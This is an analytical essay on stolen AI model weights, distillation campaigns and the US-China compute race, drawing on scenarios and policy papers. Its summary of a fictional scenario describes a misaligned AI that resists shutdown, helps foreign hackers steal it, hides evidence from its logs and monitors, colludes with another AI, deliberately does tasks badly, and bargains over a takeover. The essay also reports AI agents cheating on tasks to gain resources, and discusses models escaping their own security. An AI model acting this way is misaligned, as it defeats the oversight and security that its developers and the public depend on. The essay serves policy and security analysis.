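Suppose an American company is six months ahead and about to hand its research over to AI when China steals a copy of its model. Harris and Harris would see this as a disaster, because the United States loses both its strategic advantage and the time it needed to learn to control superintelligence. In the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, China would never have let the United States exploit that lead anyway, and the theft narrows the gap without anyone having to attack a data centre.

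In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a reader defending the paper that relies on sabotage called weight theft arguably "a type of maiming attack". Wildeford and Delaney suggest that theft could keep China competitive even if its AI industry fell behind. In that case, perhaps no country would ever get the decisive lead that sabotage is supposed to prevent.

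That would reduce the harm from theft but not eliminate it. The stolen model could start a takeoff in a second country, and Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of any takeoff run at full speed. The threat of sabotage would have to restrain the thief as well as the original leader.

Deterrence may not restrain either side. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which a rival knows it has to act. Attacking would also be very risky, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, so it has little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this point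 in their reply. If deterrence fails and the United States has secured its weights only against terrorists, it ends up in the race that Harris and Harris fear, against a rival that has the best American model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a recognisable line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They don't think the line has to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with force, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Even if a threat of sabotage doesn't stop a project, it forces the owner to spend research money on protection.

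*AI 2027* is less encouraging about sabotage. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence only about four months after developing a superhuman AI researcher, and China prepares for American retaliation before stealing Agent-2. The scenario is fictional, but any state planning a theft has the same chance to prepare.

Sabotage can't take back a stolen model either. An attacker can wreck the data centre where the thief runs it, but the thief can easily keep a copy of the weights somewhere else. Harris and Harris, in a footnote that credits Hendrycks, apply the same reasoning to the original owner. If two countries are only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, the owner of a wrecked data centre can store its model safely and wait, but in a race the owner has to keep working at a less secure site. Secure data centres are therefore most valuable to a country that intends to race.

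Security might also help a country that mainly wants to avoid a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, whereas MAIM relies on keeping it vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive alternative, in which the United States protects its AI projects, hides how advanced they are and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They admit this is risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

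## A 2026 scenario in which a second theft puts China ahead

Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (11 January 2026), includes a theft in which, unlike those described so far, the model helps the thieves. A month after the theft, China is ahead of the United States, whereas in *AI 2027* it draws level at best.

Veld keeps the dates of *AI 2027* and deliberately changes two things. First, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind it at the start of 2027. Veld thought this was closer to how the real race looked in early 2026. Second, Agent-4, OpenBrain's first superhuman AI researcher, resists being shut down. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, admits in a comment published with the scenario that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the original.

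The scenario's smaller changes are that making AI safe is slightly easier, the American government reacts more competently, and AI is more persuasive. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible.

### A theft that everyone notices and one that nobody does

DeepCent begins 2027 more than six months behind. As in *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 early in the year and the Americans notice. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three American companies. The companies cooperate, but none will slow down for security because their American rivals are so close.

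DeepCent trains Agent-2 further and calls the result Deep-1, which brings it closer to the Americans but not past them. OpenBrain soon turns its own copy of Agent-2 into Agent-3, and by September it has Agent-4. This resembles *AI 2027*, in which DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace after the theft because it has fewer chips.

Agent-4 has long-term goals that conflict with OpenBrain's, and it expects the company to find out. It could try to copy itself out of the data centre, but being stolen by China would give it more chips to run on, an innocent explanation if OpenBrain discovered the copy, and a powerful ally. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common in the story, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work. In early October it lets an attempt succeed and covers the tracks, and even the hackers don't know they had help.

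By then Deep-1 is practically running DeepCent's research. Its human managers worry that the stolen model might be an American trick, but they give Deep-1 a copy to study and leave Deep-1 largely alone. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly agree to work together. Each needs the other to seize power, so neither has a reason to break the agreement yet. Soon hundreds of thousands of copies of both are working throughout DeepCent's research pipeline.

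The first theft helps make the second one useful. Deep-1 is a version of Agent-2. Without it, DeepCent's best model would have been one it had built itself, more than six months behind. The company might not have trusted that model to run its research, and Agent-4 would have had a much weaker ally.

### Why China takes the lead

The second theft differs from the first in three ways: the stolen model is much better and tries to help, the United States stops using its own copy, and nobody raises an alarm. *AI 2027* helps separate the effects of the first two differences, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 in one ending and gives it up in the other.

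| | The US keeps using Agent-4 | The US shuts Agent-4 down |
|---|---|---|
| **China has stolen only Agent-2** | The American lead grows to three months by November (*AI 2027*, first ending) | The two countries are level by December (*AI 2027*, second ending) |
| **China has also stolen Agent-4** | Neither scenario covers this; the US would probably stay slightly ahead | China is ahead in early November (Veld's scenario) |

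Agent-4 is a much better researcher than Agent-2, and it teaches Deep-1 its methods. Stolen weights usually reveal only some of a company's algorithmic secrets, but a cooperative model can explain them. By late October Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. DeepCent then freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but loses little because Deep-2 has already learned so much from them.

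This wouldn't have put China ahead by itself, since Deep-2 is still slightly worse than Agent-4. Even with the same model, DeepCent would probably have made slower progress than OpenBrain. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain a research progress multiplier of 70 in October. If DeepCent had half as many chips as OpenBrain, as it does in that scenario, its multiplier would be about 43 by Douglas's rule of thumb.

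The American shutdown turns a near tie into a Chinese lead. On 10 October a whistleblower gives the press a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. They run hundreds of tests in a week. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so the results are ambiguous. The government's experts still think Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and that further training probably wouldn't fix it. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4.

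After the shutdown, the best American model still in use is Elara-3, which had been falling behind OpenBrain's models for months. Even so, the shutdown should set the United States back less here than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has no such alternative and must build a safer model first. The second theft therefore probably explains more of the difference between the two scenarios than is apparent from the table.

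The missing alarm matters mainly because the White House decides to shut Agent-4 down without knowing that China has it too. An alarm can't bring back a stolen file, and in *AI 2027* the American retaliation for the first theft does no serious immediate damage. But if the White House had known about the second theft, it might have kept Agent-4 running, attacked DeepCent's data centres or tried to persuade China to shut down its copy at the same time. On the other hand, proof that Agent-4 had helped with its own theft would have been a very strong reason to stop using it. It isn't clear which consideration would have mattered more.

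An undetected theft is plausible. The specialists whom Dean polled thought the government was slightly more likely than not to miss an ordinary theft for at least a month, and in this scenario the model is hiding the evidence. By early November, however, American intelligence can see that DeepCent's model has improved vastly in less than two months, but doesn't know why.

### Back in front within a month

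China's lead lasts about a month. NeuroMorph merged into Elaris in October, and in November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute. A similar merger in *AI 2027* favours OpenBrain, but in this scenario Elaris gets the chips because Elara-3 looks increasingly trustworthy and OpenBrain's fallback, Agent-3, doesn't. More than 300,000 automated researchers work to improve Elara-3, and a fifth of Elaris's compute goes to alignment and control. By early December the United States is narrowly ahead again.

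China also loses control of the model it stole. Before DeepCent finishes shutting Agent-4 down, the model copies itself to several commercial data centres around the world. On 5 November it releases its own weights to the public. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them and claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

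The United States threatens to punish any country that uses Agent-4. It also sets aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for the model. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously.

After the release, any government with enough chips can run the model that helped put China ahead. None of these governments catches up with the United States, and they expect to fall further behind because America has far more compute. Veld also attributes the American recovery to compute, so even in a scenario where a theft puts China ahead, the United States regains the lead a few weeks later because of its chips.

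The new users don't fully control Agent-4 either. It can refuse a task that conflicts with its goals, or do it badly on purpose, and further training doesn't change those goals. Any thief would therefore get Agent-4's help only when the model saw an advantage in giving it, whereas they could train away an ordinary model's safety restrictions and use it freely.

On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many weapons by now, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect American chips to make Elara-3 far stronger than the two of them. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and get three quarters of the rest of the universe.

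Elara-3 tells the White House, which agrees. A public treaty pauses AI development, at first by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The three AIs design another AI to enforce both the treaty and their private deal. The United States eventually leads a world government. Deep-2 gets half of space, twice Agent-4's share, partly because China's leaders trust it and China is so powerful. China's leaders get nothing, because Deep-2 never tells them about the deal and they later lose power.

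### Guarding the weights from the model itself

RAND's security levels describe how well a company can keep out human attackers, including disloyal employees. A company could meet level 4, or even level 5, while assuming it can trust its own security software. In *AI 2027*, that assumption holds when China steals Agent-2, and an AI agent monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the theft first. Once Agent-4 does that sort of work, the monitoring hides the second theft.

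Dean treats the danger from the model as a separate risk. The security forecast for *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's best model a 4% chance of being able to copy itself out of the company's servers in August 2027, and a 30% chance in December, when the weights are at level 5. Dean explains that the model may be better placed than any outsider to notice mistakes in its own security. By then it may also have written most of the code that guards it.

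These percentages don't cover the case where a thief and the model work together. A model that escapes alone has to get through every defence and find somewhere to run. In Veld's scenario, Chinese hackers are already trying to get in and have a data centre ready to run the model, so Agent-4 only has to let them in. Adding Dean's estimate of the chance of an escape to the chance of an ordinary theft would therefore understate the risk.

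The timing of the second theft fits Dean's forecast better than the low percentages suggest. Ten specialists estimated how good at hacking an AI would have to be to escape from a level 4 data centre. Their combined estimate was that it would have to solve problems that take a top human team about 300 days. Dean expects OpenBrain's models to reach that standard around October 2027, the month of the theft.

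One obvious defence is to keep a model away from the systems that guard it and use people or less capable models there instead. A company would need to do this before investigating the model, because an investigation can give the model a reason to escape. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it expects OpenBrain to let it design its successor and escaping would put that at risk. In Veld's scenario, it acts once the evidence against it builds up.

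Physical limits on outside connections might also have prevented Veld's second theft, however willing the model was to help, if no software could lift them. Under the limits that OpenBrain sets after the first theft in *AI 2027*, even a five-terabyte model, the size Dean expects by December, would take more than six weeks to copy. But Agent-4 first appears in September and China has all of it by early October, which is possible only if OpenBrain left faster connections open or Agent-4 could reopen them.

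American officials in *AI 2027* worry most that a rogue AI might escape and form this kind of alliance with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody knows how to plan for that, so they settle for a system that can shut down a data centre in an emergency. The system could not stop a copy already running in China.

### The assumptions behind the reversal

The second theft requires a model that would act against its own company, which has become easier to believe since Veld wrote. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. Agent-4 does something harder, since it plans for its own shutdown and correctly predicts that a foreign AI will cooperate. But it no longer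 seems safe to assume that a model will stay out of a dispute about its own security.

For its plan to work, Agent-4 also needs someone to try to steal it. The Chinese campaigns that the NSA, CISA and FBI described in September 2026 copied models' outputs, so they aren't evidence that attempts to steal weights are common. But the agencies were writing about companies, and a state's intelligence service might have different aims. The plan would also have been much riskier if Deep-1 had been loyal to DeepCent, because Deep-1 could have reported Agent-4's offer to its managers.

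One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the scenario overrated stolen weights and neglected the fight over chips, in which countries might destroy chip factories for long-term advantage. Destroying factories could matter a lot over several years, but China's lead in the scenario lasts about a month, and in that time the chips already in data centres matter much more. The scenario does include an attack on a data centre. If Iran's drones had destroyed enough of Elaris's chips in November, before Elara-3 caught up, China might have stayed ahead.

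The American recovery also depends on Elara-3, a good model that the United States can fall back on after giving up Agent-4. It has this option because three companies are near the front, and Veld argues that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment. But Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. If Elara-3 had also looked untrustworthy, the United States would have had to run it anyway or start again while China was ahead. Having several leading companies also gives spies more places to steal from. A law passed during the summer in the story adds the Department of Energy to those places by requiring the companies to give it their weights for testing.

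Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he says similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. Another reader asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove to Elara-3 that they had such dangerous weapons while keeping them secret. These doubts mostly concern the ending, and China could still have taken the lead in November if the treaty had failed.

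The American decision to shut Agent-4 down is a bigger assumption. One reader thought the government would never destroy such a powerful weapon and would secretly keep using it while pretending to have shut it down. The AI Futures Project has since become sceptical of unilateral restraint too. In its July 2026 policy proposal, *AI 2040*, Larsen, Kokotajlo and others don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they're right, the United States would probably have kept Agent-4 and stayed slightly ahead, but it would have been relying on a model that had already helped China steal it.

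## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: chips and copied outputs decide the lead

In Veld's scenario, the United States uses its chips to regain a lead it lost through theft. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, leaves out the theft of weights. It describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. The outcome depends on whether Chinese companies can still get American chips and train their models on the outputs of American models.

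### Two futures for 2028

Anthropic expects the gap in chips to widen if Washington tightens its controls. In this scenario, Chinese chipmakers stay years behind, partly because they can't buy the most advanced machines or get repairs for the ones they own. Better-funded enforcement makes it harder for Chinese companies to smuggle in chips or to use chips in data centres abroad. All the leading AI companies are American. When one of them releases a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030.

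The American lead also reinforces itself, much as OpenBrain's does after the theft in *AI 2027*, because more chips allow more experiments and better algorithms.

If Washington relaxes its controls or leaves gaps in them, China still makes too few good chips, but its models stay close to the American ones. Its companies smuggle chips, rent them in other countries, distill American models and use those models to speed up their own research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't sell Agent-2, so China has to steal it to get that kind of research help. Real companies sell most of their good models, so a rival can get some of the benefit of a theft by paying for access.

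In this future, China could gain more from AI than the United States, even with slightly worse models. Anthropic expects the Chinese government to push AI into the economy and the armed forces faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services abroad from data centres full of older chips, which China can spare because its own market uses American chips. In the introduction, Anthropic also warns of Chinese companies overtaking America, but in the scenario they only reach near-parity.

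Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage", but it never considers that China might steal model weights, and none of its recommendations is about protecting them. It wants the US government to close the gaps in the chip controls, make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, help companies share information about these attacks, and promote American AI abroad.

### The company's interest and its critics

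Anthropic stands to gain from what it recommends. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so stricter rules on who may use American models would cost it little. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connects the company's dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's stock-market listing and to whether a leading AI company can defend its position. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing of the paper "no coincidence". The paper came out in the month of President Trump's planned trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

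This doesn't make the paper wrong. But much of the public evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, questions seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. One is the date when AI will become smarter than almost all humans. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected this in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts it in 2028. If it is ten or more years away, chip controls look much worse, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and escape them.

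Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use faster. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies of this kind, such as electricity, and found that each took decades to spread. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks.

Ding's history applies more to armies and economies than to AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it. Ding expects delays at these companies too. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of its code, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's mistakes. One reader replied that Ding was still too dismissive of AI speeding up its own development. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in November 2026 supports this objection.

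### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on what Claude did better than other models, such as coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks by itself.

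DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples that could be used to train another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A company can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns to give answers Claude would grade highly.

Because Anthropic doesn't serve China, the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours when the model was released during its campaign.

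The next campaign that Anthropic reported was larger than the previous three combined. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators were after Claude's skill in software engineering and long tasks.

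That comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a single account might not look suspicious. Anthropic says it finds these campaigns by looking for coordination, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations against each. The agencies accuse Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government ordered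 them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI.

The agencies suggest that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. This would make a rival doubt the value of what it had taken, as would the hidden backdoors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest announcing. The Next Web points out that customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

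### What copied outputs transfer, and what stolen weights transfer

A company doing distillation gives its own model a start in a new skill by training it on a stronger model's answers, preferably with the reasoning included. The company then uses reinforcement learning to make the model very good at that skill.

Another model's outputs can't replace that second step. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing power. A distiller therefore still needs many chips, as well as engineers who know how to run this kind of training.

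Someone who steals the weights gets the results of every stage of training at once, including broad knowledge that is hard to pass on through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with models distilled from it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5% using 37 billion parameters at a time, while the distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The losses were smaller on a mathematics test, where even the smallest model scored 83.9% against R1's 97.3%.

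A thief can also distill the stolen model into its own models, and do it better than a rival who has to buy access. It can query the model without accounts and see its full reasoning. It can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which makes distillation more exact and which companies generally don't show their customers.

Distillation has some advantages over theft. Stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, whereas MiniMax could switch to distilling Anthropic's new model within a day. A company can also reuse the distilled data to train later models of whatever size suits its chips. It can sell or publish those models more safely than a stolen one, which the original company might recognise.

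A distiller also gets to use the leader's chips, while a thief has to run the stolen model on its own. When a Chinese company asks Claude a question, the computers that serve Anthropic's customers generate the answer. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks it is much easier to get access to banned models than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

But a company can only distill a model it can use. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models in-house or release them only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. In a takeoff, the model that does the leader's research might never go on sale, and a rival would have to steal it or use an insider, as China does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

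### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic said in February that the rapid advances of these Chinese companies depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies went further in September, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The number of exchanges indicates the scale of the companies' effort but doesn't measure how much their models improved.

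Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a company reach a similar level of capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, which was built partly by distillation and beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's small "mini" models may also have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere.

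If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as RAND's figures imply, a three- to sixfold saving from distillation equals roughly five to eight months of progress. On that basis, the best Chinese models might be about twice as far behind without distillation. This is probably an upper estimate for most companies, since the savings in Epoch AI's examples partly reflect other improvements.

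Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it does in Anthropic's scenarios. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to noticeably improve its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert doesn't consider it crucial to the companies' success. Training a model on another model's answers is also harder than it sounds, and sometimes makes the trained model worse.

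Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek covers only Claude, but the agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT, Gemini and Grok as well. Later campaigns were larger. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed Moonshot's and MiniMax's were, Alibaba collected roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens in six weeks.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that distillation was becoming less useful because companies were getting more of their improvement from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late to help train Kimi K3. Lambert also found that the best model to distill from is often a smaller one, not the most capable. A company that lost access to Claude and GPT could therefore use a good open model instead, although it might still want to use the American models to train a new skill. The newsletter Interconnected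 similarly predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, mostly the smaller independent ones.

Test scores don't settle the question. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) finds that Chinese companies have been improving faster than American ones on one popular index since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could be the reason, but followers also benefit from knowing which approaches work, and some may be training their models for the skills that well-known tests measure.

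Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months, but it is unlikely to explain most of what they can do. If so, cutting it off would lengthen the American lead but would not by itself produce Anthropic's figure of one to two years, which also depends on chips.

### China's chips

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which widen the American advantage, and Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, which narrows it.

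Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. That would be a bigger gap than today's if China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI has estimated, because all other countries combined would then have less than eight times as much as China.

The 11-fold figure gives some support to the 12-to-24-month lead. At fifteenfold annual growth, a country with an eleventh of the compute would be about 11 months behind if it knew all the same methods. For a two-year lead, the United States would also have to keep some of its methods secret or speed up its research with AI that China doesn't have.

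For now, Chinese companies use more American chips than the export controls are meant to allow. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, according to American officials and press reports that Anthropic cites. Alibaba and ByteDance were legally training their main models in Southeast Asia, because the law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use.

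Washington has since begun to close that gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these overseas chips entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast. If it had been keeping pace with the Americans, it would then fall another six months behind each year.

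Chinese chips can't easily fill the gap. Epoch AI's November estimate put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the biggest in China, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek runs its V4 model on Huawei chips, but that most of Huawei's AI chips had historically come from Taiwan, in violation of sanctions. A Chinese blogger attributed V4's inability to handle images to a shortage of computing power and money.

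Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, since China might make more of its own chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. The table compares estimates from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI; Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the blogger scaling01. CAISI's estimates come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and its earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). AISI's come from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

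| Source | Chinese model | Closest American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | Leading models of about August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
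| AISI, hacking only | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4 months |

These fit the longer record. Epoch AI finds that the lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, averaging seven. AISI put the lag in hacking at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026, and its estimate has changed little since. AISI compared open models with closed ones, but the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

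Some comparisons make the two countries look closer. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap "has effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

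A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as Mythos Preview's 93%. But on a private CAISI test that Z.ai couldn't have prepared its model for, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Similarly, Kimi K3 matched the best American models on several coding tests but did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

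The figures in the table all describe the past. Scaling01 also forecast that Chinese companies would take 8.6 to 8.8 months to match Mythos Preview, the best American model at the time, which would be late December 2026. This forecast is the relevant figure for a pause like the one OpenBrain considers. Chinese companies may have caught up sooner than forecast, at least in hacking, since AISI found that Moonshot's October model already performed about as well as Mythos 5.

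These estimates all exclude unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, China is further behind than the estimates suggest. A thief would want one of those unreleased models, so a theft could gain China more time than the public figures suggest.

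### The public record of weight theft

Headlines about China stealing American AI are usually about distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) covers the September advisory, which accuses Chinese companies of sending queries to American models. The White House memo that Axios reported in April was also about distillation. The government did not accuse China of copying a model's weights in either case.

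Claims that states have already stolen frontier weights still rest mainly on anonymous sources cited by Harris and Harris. The better-documented cases at Google and OpenAI involved secrets rather than weights.

Distillation is also much more likely to become public than weight theft. It leaves records in the leader's systems, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise it. A company whose weights were stolen might not know, and if it did, it might tell only the government. Public evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often each happens.

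The distillation campaigns could be a clue that Claude's weights haven't been stolen, since a company that had them would have less reason to buy access through 25,000 fake accounts. But it might still do so to use American computers, or because the newest model might be better than the one it had stolen. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might also not share it with Alibaba or MiniMax.

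China would have more reason to steal model weights in the Anthropic scenario where America has a long lead. A stolen model gains China little while Chinese models are only months behind and American ones can be distilled. If Washington stopped chip smuggling and distillation, and the lead grew to two years, stolen weights could give China a model it couldn't otherwise match until 2029 or 2030. China would still have perhaps an eleventh of America's compute, so it could run fewer copies and would find it hard to keep up afterwards. But it could use the model for hacking or weapons research immediately.

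Anthropic's recommendations would therefore work better if the weights were much more secure than Anthropic's own were in December 2026, when their protection was at level 3 at best.

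## How long a stolen lead lasts: a worked calculation

A small calculation illustrates which quantities determine how long a thief benefits from a stolen model. It doesn't come from any of the scenarios.

### If research moves at a steady pace

Suppose a thief copies the leader's best model and spends *a* months adapting it, making no progress in that time. It then advances at a fraction *p* of the leader's pace. If the leader's pace is constant, after *t* months the leader has done *t* months of research and the thief has done *p*(*t* − *a*). The thief's lag is therefore

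lag = (1 − p)t + pa.

If the thief was *L* months behind before the theft, it is that far behind again after

(L − pa) / (1 − p) months,

provided that it finishes adapting the model before then.

This example assumes a six-month lead and two months of adaptation. A thief with half the leader's chips might move at half the leader's pace, and the leader would regain its six-month lead after 10 months. A thief with an eleventh of the leader's chips, roughly China's position in the estimate Anthropic cites for tighter controls, might have a *p* of 0.09, and the leader would regain its lead after about 6.4 months. If chips hardly mattered and *p* were 0.9, it would take 42 months.

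Even a thief that makes no progress benefits for six months, because the leader needs that long to rebuild its lead. Raising *p* from 0.09 to 0.5 extends the benefit by less than four months, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 extends it by 32. Adaptation time also matters most for a fast thief. With each extra month of adaptation, the leader regains its old lead nine months sooner at *p* = 0.9, one month sooner at 0.5 and only three days sooner at 0.09.

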